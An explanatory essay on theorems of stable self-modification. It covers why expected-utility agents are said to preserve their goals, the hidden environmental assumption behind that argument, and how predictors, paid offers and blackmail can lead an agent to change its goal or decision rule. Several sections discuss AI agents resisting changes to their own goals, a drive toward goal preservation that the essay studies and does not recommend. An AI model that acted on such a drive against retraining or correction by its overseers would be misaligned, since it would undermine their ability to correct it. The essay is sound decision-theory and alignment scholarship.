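# The no-Newcomb condition: why proofs of stable self-modification must exclude predictors that reward or threaten agents for their goals

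## What do theorems about stable self-modification try to prove?

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, goal or decision rule, or builds a successor that replaces it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a program or a robot. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its own computer by running into a rock. The robot changes its later behaviour on purpose and the rover does so by accident, but in both cases a different agent acts from then on.

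Several researchers have tried to prove that an agent with this power would not use it to change its present goal or way of deciding. Their proofs assume, roughly, that nothing in the agent's surroundings inspects or predicts the agent and then rewards or punishes it for what it is. The name "no-Newcomb condition" for such an assumption comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a being that predicts choices.

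### Utility functions, policies and successors

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent whose utility function counts paperclips runs a factory machine with two speeds. At the fast speed, the machine makes 100 paperclips a day with probability 0.8 and jams and makes none with probability 0.2, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 100 = 80. At the slow speed it always makes 70, so the agent runs it fast. Suppose also that a warning light comes on one day in ten and means that the chance of a jam has risen to one half. On those days the fast speed has an expected utility of only 50, so the slow speed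 is better.

A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action after each possible observation. Here the best policy is "fast when the light is off, slow when it is on", and its expected utility is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79 paperclips a day. Always running fast would yield 77.

One night the agent can replace its program with one whose utility function counts staples. The agent's successor is whichever program runs the factory in the morning, even if that is the old program unchanged. The staple program would make 200 staples a day and no paperclips, which is a score of 200 by its own utility function. But the agent making the choice still counts paperclips, so it scores the staple program 0 and the old program 79, and keeps the old program. The arguments for stable goals rest on the agent judging its possible successors by its present utility function.

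### Gandhi's pill and the default claim

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals for this reason, and Everitt and colleagues set out to turn the argument into a theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the argument with a story in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. Gandhi, who does not want anyone to commit murder, is offered a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead him to kill people, which he now regards as bad. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer, an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, turns down any change that would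 make it stop wanting paperclips, because its successor would then make fewer.

This holds whether or not the goal is a good one. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the same maximizer refuses to become an agent that promotes the welfare of sapient life. It considers only how many paperclips will result from running the new program, not whether the program is justified.

Yudkowsky's claim holds only "by default". Gandhi has to know what the pill does, and an agent that poorly understands how its code relates to events in the world may rewrite itself into something it would have rejected. The Arbital entry therefore distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. An agent that chooses by consequences and understands how its code relates to the world will want to keep its preferences. To succeed, it also needs skill at self-modification, or enough caution to leave its code alone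 until it has a safe way to change it.

Another gap matters more for the theorems. In the story, the pill affects the world only through what Gandhi does later. But if others can see an agent's goals and respond to them, those goals have effects before the agent has done anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended the default claim under the name "goal-content integrity", but he also listed situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. A partner may refuse a deal unless it can trust the agent to keep its side, so the agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. Others may also have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives the agent a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The most direct case is an offer of resources in exchange for a different goal.

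Bostrom also lists agents that have goals about their own goals, and agents that discard part of a utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Both cases can arise when nobody is predicting or inspecting the agent. An assumption about predictors and inspectors therefore does not rule them out, and a proof has to deal with them separately.

### What stays the same, and how firmly

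A theorem about stable self-modification may concern the agent's utility function, as in the story of the pill. It may instead concern the decision rule, which is how the agent chooses an action based on its beliefs and utility function. The factory agent, for example, could keep counting paperclips but change how it weighs its options. Or the theorem may concern only the agent's observable behaviour.

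A guarantee about one of these does not cover the others. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least where self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives the highest utility to each action that agrees with the policy. Two agents can therefore behave alike and want different things. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term "effective policy" for an agent's outward behaviour with the self-modification taken out. They compare a robot that alters its circuits with a soldering iron to one that only pretends to solder and afterwards acts just as the altered robot would. Both have the same effective policy, though only the first has new wiring.

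That is not always a defect. Most designers would welcome a self-modification that made a program run faster and left its behavior essentially unchanged. Everitt and colleagues give this as a reason not to penalize all self-modification in the utility function.

The theorems also differ in how strong their conclusions are. Demski and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent "does not strictly prefer" to modify itself. No change scores higher than staying the same, but a change may score equally high, and an agent facing a tie can go either way. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches the stronger conclusion that the agent will not modify itself, by building in a tie-breaking rule that lets the agent change itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard thought the rule reasonable, since self-modification takes effort and a tie offers nothing in return. But his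 conclusion depends partly on the rule, and an agent without it might modify itself when there is a tie.

Ties can lead an agent to make a harmful change. Suppose the factory agent predicts its future as though the old program would go on making the choices, whatever it installs tonight. It then expects 79 paperclips a day from the staple program too, so it is indifferent between the two programs and may install the staple one. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard's proposition establishes only that some optimal policy makes no self-modifications, and this holds even for agents that make this prediction error. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy of agents that do foresee the effects of a change. Such an agent may still rewrite itself, but however it breaks ties, the policies it adopts later remain optimal by its original utility function. The theorem does not cover changes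 that somebody else makes to the agent.

An agent is reflectively stable if, by its own standards, it does not prefer to become a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky uses the term more strictly in *Reflective stability*, where a stable agent builds only successors that think as it does in the respect at issue. His example is a satisficer, an agent content with any option that reaches some threshold. If the factory agent were content with 60 paperclips a day, it would approve of a successor with the same standard, but also of a maximizer that made 79. Yudkowsky therefore calls the satisficer reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

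### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

An agent can keep its utility function and still have reason to change its decision rule. The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, which describes a being whose predictions of your choices are almost certainly correct. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the being is an alien named Omega. Omega is now a stock character in this literature, an imagined being that can predict or inspect an agent and keeps its word.

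Omega presents two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made the prediction and left.

| Your choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

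An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action with the best expected effects. It takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action that would be the best news in expectation. It takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. It also takes only the opaque box, because an agent with that commitment can expect to find the box full.

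CDT and EDT both maximize expected utility, but they interpret "the probability of a state if one performs an act" differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and counts each dollar as one unit of utility. Under EDT, the act is evidence about whether the opaque box is full, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Under CDT, only the act's causal effects matter, so the opaque box has the same probability p of being full whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p.

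EDT and UDT agree here but disagree in other cases. In one that Demski and colleagues use to motivate UDT, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. An agent that follows CDT or EDT and has just seen heads refuses, because paying now only loses $10. An agent that follows UDT pays, because before the flip a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45.

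Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. People who take one box tend to leave richer, and defenders of CDT answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. This dispute matters less for self-modification than what a CDT agent would do if it could rewrite itself before Omega made the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would eagerly bind itself to taking one box. At that stage the change would causally affect the prediction, and so the million. Causal decision theorists can accept this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, they may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is itself irrational. The agent still wants dollars as before, but by its own standards it does better to stop deciding as CDT advises. A theorem that CDT agents keep their decision rule would therefore be false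 in any world that contained this problem and gave them time to prepare.

### The condition and its names

A no-Newcomb condition is any assumption in a self-modification theorem that rules out environments which respond to the agent's make-up or predicted choices in a way the proof cannot handle. How much it must rule out depends on the agent's decision theory. A proof about CDT agents must exclude Newcomb's problem, at least where the agent can rewrite itself before the prediction. A proof about UDT agents can often allow a predictor to set any payoffs, provided that they depend only on the agent's policy and not on how the agent arrives at it. This weaker condition is a fairness assumption.

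"No-Newcomb condition" is a descriptive label, as the condition has no established name. Most authors speak of "fairness". Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair when the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and Newcomb's problem is fair by that standard. Arbital calls a similar idea "algorithm-independence". In Newcomb's original version, Omega leaves the opaque box empty if the agent tries to decide by flipping a coin. This penalizes a method of choosing, so the Arbital entry suggests an Omega that can predict coin flips instead. Everitt and colleagues assume "modification independence", which requires, among other things, that the agent's next observation not depend on its self-modifications. These terms are not interchangeable, and a problem that one author accepts as fair may violate the assumptions of another author's proof.

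Demski and colleagues study tiling, the persistence of an agent's properties through a series of self-modifications or successors. They doubt that any tiling theorem can do without a fairness assumption, because the environment could otherwise punish tiling.

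## How can an offer of resources make an agent change its goal?

An agent that cares only about paperclips may get more of them by coming to care about something else too, if somebody offers it resources to change. The usual argument for stable goals seems to rule this out, but a large enough offer makes one step of the argument false. Informal versions leave out that step, which appears when the argument is written as a proof.

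### The stability argument as a proof

Let U be the agent's present utility function, and let W be any utility function that it could install instead. A successor follows the policy that does best by its own utility function, which is π_U if it still has U and π_W if it has W. E[U | π] is the amount of U that the agent expects if its successor follows π. For the factory agent, E[U | π_U] is 79 paperclips a day, and E[U | π_W] is 0 if W counts staples.

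The agent has U when it makes its choice, so it judges every possible successor by U. By the definition of π_U, no policy has a higher expected U, and so

E[U | π_W] ≤ E[U | π_U].

It seems to follow that the agent cannot gain by installing W. But the agent is choosing a successor, and a successor has a utility function as well as a policy. The agent needs to compare E[U | W, π_W], the paperclips it expects if it installs W and the successor follows π_W, with E[U | U, π_U], the paperclips it expects if it keeps U and the successor follows π_U. The inequality above settles that comparison only if, for every utility function W and every policy π,

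E[U | W, π] = E[U | π].

This is the hidden step. It means that the utility function matters only through the policy. Once the agent knows what its successor would do in every situation, learning what the successor wants does not change the number of paperclips it expects. With this step in place the proof is complete:

E[U | W, π_W] = E[U | π_W] ≤ E[U | π_U] = E[U | U, π_U].

The inequality holds by definition, but the two equalities are assumptions about the environment. They are a little stronger than the proof needs. If the environment rewarded the agent for keeping U, the agent would have even more reason to keep it. The proof can fail only if adopting some other utility function would produce more paperclips than keeping U, with the same policy.

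Informal versions of the argument cover this only briefly. In Yudkowsky's *Preference stability*, an agent called Clippy reasons that if it changes its goal, its future self will make fewer paperclips, and so fewer paperclips will exist. Both inferences can fail. A future self that cares less about paperclips might still make more of them if it had more wire. Even if it made none, more paperclips might exist because someone else had made them.

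The hidden step is easy to miss because people naturally equate a goal with the behaviour it produces. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulations of an agent that builds cars and can create successors with other reward functions, which play the role of utility functions here. The paper calls a successor's function "materially different" only if it leads the successor to choose actions that no longer maximize the original function. In one phase of the simulation, the agent builds petrol cars, and it would still build them if the reward for an electric car were changed to any value below 2. The agent avoids materially different functions but has no incentive to avoid other changes. This way of sorting reward functions is sensible as long as nothing outside the agent reads them.

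### An offer that breaks the hidden step

Suppose an agent has 100 units of matter and can make one paperclip or one staple from each. Its utility function U counts paperclips, so if nobody interferes, the agent makes 100 of them. Omega offers it R more units of matter if it installs a utility function W that will lead its successor to spend half its matter on staples. One such W is the number of paperclips or the number of staples, whichever is smaller. A successor maximizes this by making equal numbers of both. Omega reads the successor's code and delivers the matter if it finds W there.

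If the agent refuses, it gets 100 paperclips. If it accepts, the successor has 100 + R units and makes (100 + R)/2 paperclips. The agent accepts when

(100 + R)/2 > 100,

which is to say when R is more than 100. With R = 900, the successor has 1,000 units and makes 500 paperclips, against 100 for an agent that keeps its goal.

The following table gives the number of paperclips for each combination of utility function and policy when R = 900.

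| Utility function installed | Matter available | Policy π_U: all paperclips | Policy π_W: half paperclips, half staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100 units | 100 | 50 |
| W | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 500 |

In each row π_U does better than π_W, as the proof requires. But the half-and-half policy, π_W, yields 50 paperclips with U installed and 500 with W installed, so E[U | U, π_W] and E[U | W, π_W] differ and the hidden step is false. The agent would most like the 1,000 paperclips in the lower row, but it cannot get them because a successor with W follows π_W. It can therefore get 100 paperclips by keeping U or 500 by switching to W.

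*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind Everitt and colleagues' formal version of the stability argument. The agent must evaluate the future by its current utility function, be able to predict how a self-modification will affect its later policy, and have a utility function that does not itself endorse self-modification. The agent in this example meets all three, since it judges outcomes by the number of paperclips throughout, knows that its successor will make staples, and places no value on rewriting itself. It still changes its goal, so the list needs a further assumption about the environment. The theorem itself includes one, called "modification independence".

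The price depends on how much the agent gives up and on how much it has. If the agent starts with M units and its successor would spend a share f of all its matter on paperclips, the agent accepts when f(M + R) > M, or

R > M(1/f − 1).

To make an agent with 100 units accept a successor that spends 1% of its matter on staples, Omega must offer just over one unit. For a successor that spends 90% on staples, Omega must offer more than 900 units, so a limit on what anyone can offer would prevent large changes sooner than small ones. An agent with only 10 units would accept the half-and-half successor for any offer above 10 units.

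In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave an example that fits this formula. He expected a chess-playing robot to resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But he thought a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promoted a marketer's products. A robot with hardly any computing power plays little chess even if chess is its only goal. It may play more if it accepts a second goal in exchange for better hardware, even if that goal takes up half its time.

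If the successor would want only staples, f is 0 and no amount of matter is enough to make the agent change its goal, because the successor would turn all of it into staples, which the original agent values at 0. Omega can still induce the change by offering more than 100 finished paperclips, but it would have to store them out of the successor's reach, since a staple maximizer would melt them down for the metal.

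Omega keeps its word by definition, but the offer can work even if the buyer is unreliable. Suppose the agent believes the buyer will deliver the promised 900 units with probability q. The successor divides whatever it has evenly, so it makes 500 paperclips if the buyer delivers and 50 from the original 100 units if the buyer cheats. The expected number of paperclips is 500q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 450q, which exceeds the 100 the agent would make by refusing whenever q is more than 1/9. The agent can therefore do better by accepting even if it thinks the buyer will probably cheat.

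Omega's offer can change what the agent pursues only if it requires a materially different utility function. If Omega rewarded any change to the stored utility function, the agent could double every number in U and collect the 900 units. Doubling all the utilities leaves every preference the same, so the successor would make 1,000 paperclips. The hidden step would be false in this case too, but the agent's goal would be unchanged in every respect that affects its behaviour.

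### Inspection and prediction

The forum post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives an everyday example of such an offer. Your mother takes you out to lunch and says she will pay if you change yourself so that eating animals repels you and you become a vegetarian. She can tell when you are lying, so you cannot take the free lunch and keep your taste for meat. You compare the total utility of changing with that of staying as you are, and decide you would rather go on eating meat. Her offer is too small, like an offer of fewer than 100 units to the paperclip agent, but a larger one might have succeeded.

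In these problems, which the post calls algorithm-dependent, somebody can partly see inside an agent and rewards it for its values or patterns of thought as well as its actions and decisions. People seldom face such offers because they cannot easily rewrite their own minds, and others cannot easily check whether they have. An AI could overcome both obstacles, and the post suggests that AIs might face such problems on rare occasions.

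The post also describes a case in which the agent cannot simply weigh the consequences. Its author would not want to want to kill people, even if God promised to step in before any outward sign of trying. A utility function can include such a preference about the agent's own mind. The lunch example avoids this complication because most people who eat meat do not value the desire for meat in itself.

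Your mother and Omega can make these offers without predicting anything. The agent rewrites itself, then Omega reads the new code and delivers the matter. Each event causes the next, so CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend accepting 900 units. But in Newcomb's problem, Omega acts before the agent chooses, and the three theories do not all agree.

The proof also fails in Newcomb's problem, but at a different point. The payoff there depends only on the agent's policy. If Omega predicts perfectly, any agent whose policy is to take only the opaque box finds $1,000,000 in it, whatever the agent wants, so the hidden step holds. For a CDT agent, the false assumption is that a successor with U will follow π_U. The best policy is to take one box, but a successor that decides by CDT takes both, so the agent gains by changing its decision rule before the prediction. If it can change only its utility function,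 it might give its successor a strong dislike of taking the transparent box. Prediction alone can therefore give an agent a reason to change its goal, even when the payoff doesn't depend on the goal itself.

Omega's offer to the paperclip agent becomes a prediction problem if Omega must deliver the 900 units before the agent installs W. After delivery, the agent has 1,000 units and can make 1,000 paperclips by keeping U or 500 by installing W. An agent that follows CDT or EDT keeps U. If Omega foresees this, it never delivers the matter, and the agent makes only 100 paperclips. An agent that follows UDT installs W, because a policy of installing W after delivery yields 500 paperclips and a policy of refusing yields 100.

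An inspector may also read an agent's code only to predict what the agent will do. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes Sia, a superintelligent agent who wants only paperclips. Her examiners analysed her program yesterday and gave her 100 paperclips if they predicted that she would later hand one back. Before she decides whether to do so, she can give them 90 paperclips to keep their prediction secret. Sia follows EDT, so if she doesn't know the prediction, she will hand the paperclip back, because doing so is evidence that she received the 100. Once she knows the prediction, her choice gives her no further evidence about the 100, and she will keep the paperclip.

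Suppose that Sia foresees all this. If she cannot bind her future self, she gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more, and ends up with 9. If she can bind herself at the start to hand back the single paperclip, she ends up with 99. She therefore gains 90 paperclips by committing in advance to how she will decide. She has no reason to stop wanting paperclips, because the examiners care only about her behaviour.

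### Does the agent still serve its old goal?

A defender of the stability argument might reply that the agent's goal hasn't changed. The agent accepted Omega's offer in order to get more paperclips, and the world now has 500 of them instead of 100.

This correctly describes the decision, since turning down 900 units would have been a mistake by the agent's own standard. But a theorem about stable goals also concerns what happens afterwards, and the successor no longer maximizes U. It turns half of its 1,000 units of matter into staples, when it could have made 1,000 paperclips. If somebody offered to convert its staples into paperclips for free, it would refuse, because W would fall to 0.

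The defender could save the claim by counting the rewriting as one of the agent's actions and letting the agent choose among complete plans. The plan "install W, collect the matter and divide it evenly" is then the best one by U, so the agent acts optimally by U from beginning to end. But the claim is then no longer about whether the goal persists, because it holds for any agent that picks the best available plan, including one whose best plan is to destroy itself.

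The difference matters most when one offer follows another. The agent may have some freedom in choosing W, and two utility functions that divide 1,000 units in the same way can lead the successor to respond very differently to the next offer. Suppose that, before the successor has used any of its matter, Omega offers it still more in return for a new successor that wants only staples. If W is the smaller of the two counts, the first successor refuses any amount, because a world without paperclips scores 0.

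Suppose instead that W is the square root of the number of paperclips plus the square root of the number of staples. This function also favours an even split, and its value for 500 of each is about 22.4 + 22.4 = 44.7. Omega then offers the successor another 1,500 units if it changes its goal to valuing only staples. The successor accepts, because the result would be 2,500 staples and no paperclips, for which W is √2,500 = 50. Each change was an improvement by the utility function the agent had at the time, but together they take the original agent from 100 paperclips to none. If the original agent had foreseen the second offer, it would have insisted on the other version of W or refused to change at all.

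*Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* also notes that a change is harder to judge when it affects how a person will handle later self-modifications. Becoming a vegetarian and coming to enjoy skydiving, by contrast, are mostly independent of each other, so a person can evaluate them one at a time.

An agent can also have reason to change its goal when no one inspects that goal or offers it resources. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes her goal back. She can keep her original goal only by never pressing the left button, which achieves nothing. The hidden step holds here, because the number of left presses depends only on what she presses. The proof fails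 because it assumes that the agent can keep U while following π_U, which Sia cannot do.

Gallow does find that agents have some tendency to keep their goals. The draft assumes that Sia's desires are drawn at random from all the desires she could have, and asks which choices they are likely to favour. In a simple case, Sia will choose between outcomes a and b, and changing her desires would make her choose a. If she already prefers a, she loses nothing by changing, but if she prefers b, she loses the better outcome. Gallow finds that Sia is still more likely to keep her desires than to change them even if she also cares directly about what her desires are, and expects the same to hold in many other decisions. This supports a claim about what agents usually do, which is weaker than a theorem about what they always do.

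Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, even when nobody offers it anything to change them. On their account, an agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it when the failure occurs, so there is no time at which the agent is irrational.

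A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argued that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and her choice will prevent it.

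Much of this dispute depends on which utility function an agent should use to score the future. Another participant in the same discussion distinguished two kinds of agent. One maximizes E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], where V_t0 is its initial utility function and s_t is the state of the world at time t. The other maximizes E[Σ V_t(s_t)], scoring each state by the function it has at that time, so it would want to give itself very easy goals at once. The stability proof and Omega's offer both concern agents that score the whole future by their present function, and for them the critic's verdict on Marian seems right. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent may give up its goal without being irrational, but with 900 units on offer, the paperclip agent would be irrational to keep its goal.

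### The exceptions that Omohundro, Bostrom and Armstrong listed

The developers of the stability argument knew it had exceptions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, names three and traces them all to an agent's utility function being stored physically, as part of the world.

Two of them match cases on Bostrom's list that need no inspector: goals about one's own goals, and utility functions that take a lot of resources to store. Omohundro's example of a goal about goals measures the total future time for which the function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The agent can best increase that total by overwriting the stored function. The hidden step is false in both cases. For instance, deleting an unused part of a utility function frees memory even if the successor acts exactly as before.

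Omohundro credited the remaining exception to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may add a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveal the new function to its opponent. The opponent then has reason to expect retaliation and may leave the agent alone. This case is less clear-cut than Omega's offer, because the opponent may care only about whether the agent would strike back. If so, an agent that could bind itself to retaliate would get the same protection without changing U. It would need the new goal only if showing a goal were the best way to make the commitment believable.

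Omohundro called these "odd cases", and in 2013 he still described situations where a system would want to change its utility function as rare and artificial. But besides the poor system and the marketer, the examples he gave then are not very exotic. A defeated military system might accept a modification that kept some of its original goals rather than be completely destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law to avoid prison. Both systems would be responding to a threatened loss, rather than to an offer of gain like the one made to the paperclip agent.

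Whether such situations are rare depends on how easily agents can read and rewrite themselves and one another. Bostrom pointed out that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves. If many agents could do so, such goal changes might be routine. He also noticed that the standard formal result that learning something can never make an agent worse off in expectation depends on a similar assumption, namely that other agents cannot see what the agent knows.

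His human example is a person who decides to have a child. The person may not particularly like children, but may still predict that they will come to value this child for its own sake. One explanation he considered is that the person wants certain experiences or a certain role in society, and can only have them by becoming a parent and going through the change of goals that parenthood brings. The person then accepts the change to get something they already want, as the paperclip agent does.

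Bostrom added an exception for agents that follow EDT. Such an agent might believe that the universe contains others like it, and that its own choices are evidence about theirs. It might then adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because doing so would be evidence that they will treat it well. But he observed that the agent could get an equivalent result by keeping its goal and acting at every moment as if it had the altruistic one. This would not work with Omega's offer, because an agent that keeps U and merely intends to make staples will fail the inspection.

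In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Stuart Armstrong called the claim that expected utility maximizers are stable under self-modification "almost a theorem". His caveats include that no other agent cares about the agent's internal structure, as opposed to its decisions, and that the agent is under no "social" pressure to become something different. The caveat about internal structure is close to the hidden step and rules out Omega's offer, but it still allows a predictor that cares only about what the agent will decide.

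Armstrong also required that the agent's limited abilities not affect its motivations, and that problems of self-trust and acausal trade not interfere. Self-trust is an agent's confidence in successors that reason as it does. The proof assumes that a successor with U will follow π_U. If the agent doubts that the successor will find or stick to that policy, it may expect keeping U to yield less than E[U | π_U]. A successor with a different utility function might then produce more paperclips than one with U.

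Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it expects, from reasoning about the other, that the other will do the same. Suppose a distant agent makes paperclips only if it concludes that our agent would make staples in return. If the distant agent cares only about our agent's policy, our agent can keep U and still adopt the policy of making staples, provided its decision theory lets it treat that policy as a reason to expect paperclips elsewhere. If the distant agent deals only with partners that want staples for their own sake, the hidden step fails again, even though no inspector is nearby.

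Armstrong thought the argument was somewhat stronger in the opposite direction. An agent that is not an expected utility maximizer risks losing resources for nothing, so it is under pressure to start behaving like one. But the utility function it ends up maximizing need not be the one it roughly followed before. He therefore proposed asking what stable form an unstable agent would settle into, and warned that there may be no simple answer if the instability comes from adversaries or social pressure.

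## How does blackmail differ from payment?

An agent that turns down Omega's offer of extra matter still makes its 100 paperclips, but one that turns down a blackmailer can lose most of what it has. The agent may therefore change its goal to satisfy a blackmailer, or change it earlier to discourage blackmailers from approaching it at all.

### The disputed baseline

Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline to compare against. The simplest is what the agent would have had if the other party had never dealt with it. By this test Omega makes an offer, because an agent that refuses has 100 paperclips, the same as without Omega. Someone who will destroy 80 of the paperclips unless the agent hands over 30 makes a threat, because refusing leaves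 only 20.

Philosophers dispute the baseline because it is often unclear which interaction to leave out. In a 1969 article on coercion, Nozick described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason, and who one day offers to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal looks like an offer if we leave out only the proposal, because the slave would be beaten as usual, but it looks like a threat if we leave out the owner, because there would be no beatings. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, the normal course of events, from a moral baseline, the course of events that morality requires. When the two differ, he used the one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. Kiener notes that critics have rejected both Nozick's account of the baselines and the weight he gave to the recipient's preference.

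A blackmailer could exploit a purely statistical baseline by destroying 80 of the agent's paperclips every month for a year and then "offering" to stop in return for 30. Kiener also describes David Zimmerman's argument that an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when someone offers a badly paid job and prevents the recipient from looking for work elsewhere. On this view, Omega's offer of 900 units would be closer to coercion if Omega had first blocked the agent's access to all other matter.

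Ordinary bargaining is harder to classify. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that will never settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer. But its partner would have had nothing without it, so by the no-interaction baseline it is offering $20. The paper asks how this demand differs from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The philosopher Michael Gorr tried to exclude such cases by counting only what the other party might do, not what it might fail to do. Otherwise, as *Notes to Coercion* explains, a shopkeeper who does not give goods away would be threatening the customers. The entry finds that his restrictions probably still fail to exclude some ordinary dealings.

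The dispute matters in practice to an agent that wants to build "never give in to threats" into its utility function, because it must define a threat. Too broad a definition would prevent ordinary purchases, such as buying coffee, while too narrow a definition would let blackmailers word their demands to fall outside it.

### When refusal pays

Suppose the agent has 100 paperclips and a threatener demands 30. If the agent refuses, the threatener will destroy 80, which would also set the threatener back by the equivalent of one paperclip. The agent keeps 70 if it complies and 20 if it refuses. Once it has received the threat, an agent that follows CDT or EDT complies, because 70 is more than 20.

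Now suppose that the threatener predicts perfectly and always carries out its threats, but makes one only if it expects to gain. It gains 30 by threatening an agent that would pay. It would lose one paperclip's worth of resources by threatening an agent that would refuse, so it leaves that agent alone, and the agent keeps all 100 paperclips.

The answer reverses if the threatener has committed to threatening everyone, whatever it predicts. Refusing then no longer prevents the threat and only loses 80 paperclips.

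| Agent's policy if threatened | Threatener that predicts first | Threatener committed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Refuse | 100 | 20 |

An agent that does not know which kind of threatener it will meet has to weigh the two columns. If the chance of meeting the committed kind is r, refusing yields an average of 20r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 80r paperclips, and paying yields 70. Refusing is better when r is less than 3/8, so UDT recommends it only if the agent thinks that most threateners respond to predictions.

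Payment has no such reversal. If Omega has committed to making its offer to everyone, an agent that refuses still has its 100 paperclips, so it never has to consider why Omega approached it.

### Two ways a threat can change a goal

A threatener can demand a new goal instead of paperclips. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who holds a gun to an agent's head and can scan its utility function. The villain will shoot the agent and then destroy everything it values unless the agent adopts the function the villain wants. In the paperclip example, the threatener might demand a utility function W that leads the successor to spend half its matter on staples. The agent will have 50 paperclips if it installs W and 20 if it refuses, so it should install W by its own count. Omega had to offer more than 100 units of matter for the same change. The threatener gives up nothing, because it doesn't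 have to carry out a threat that succeeds. Like Omega's offer, the demand breaks the hidden step in the stability proof.

The agent may also change its goal before anyone threatens it. Suppose it follows CDT and changes its utility function to subtract 1,000 if it ever gives in to a threat. Its successor would rather end up with 20 paperclips than give in, so a threatener that predicts its response before acting leaves it alone, and it keeps 100 paperclips instead of 70. The original agent approves of this change because it counts only paperclips. The threatener cares about what the successor will do, not about the successor's goal. An agent that follows UDT can keep the same 100 paperclips without changing its utility function.

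The same precaution does harm against a committed threatener, because the successor will refuse and lose 80 paperclips even when it knows that refusing cannot prevent anything.

### Schelling and Parfit on useful irrationality

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that seeming irrational can help someone who makes threats. A man who says he will stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Carrying out the threat would be foolish, so it works only on people who think he might do it anyway.

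Derek Parfit used the same idea as a defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a case he named after Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are some minutes away. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber does best to leave before the police arrive.

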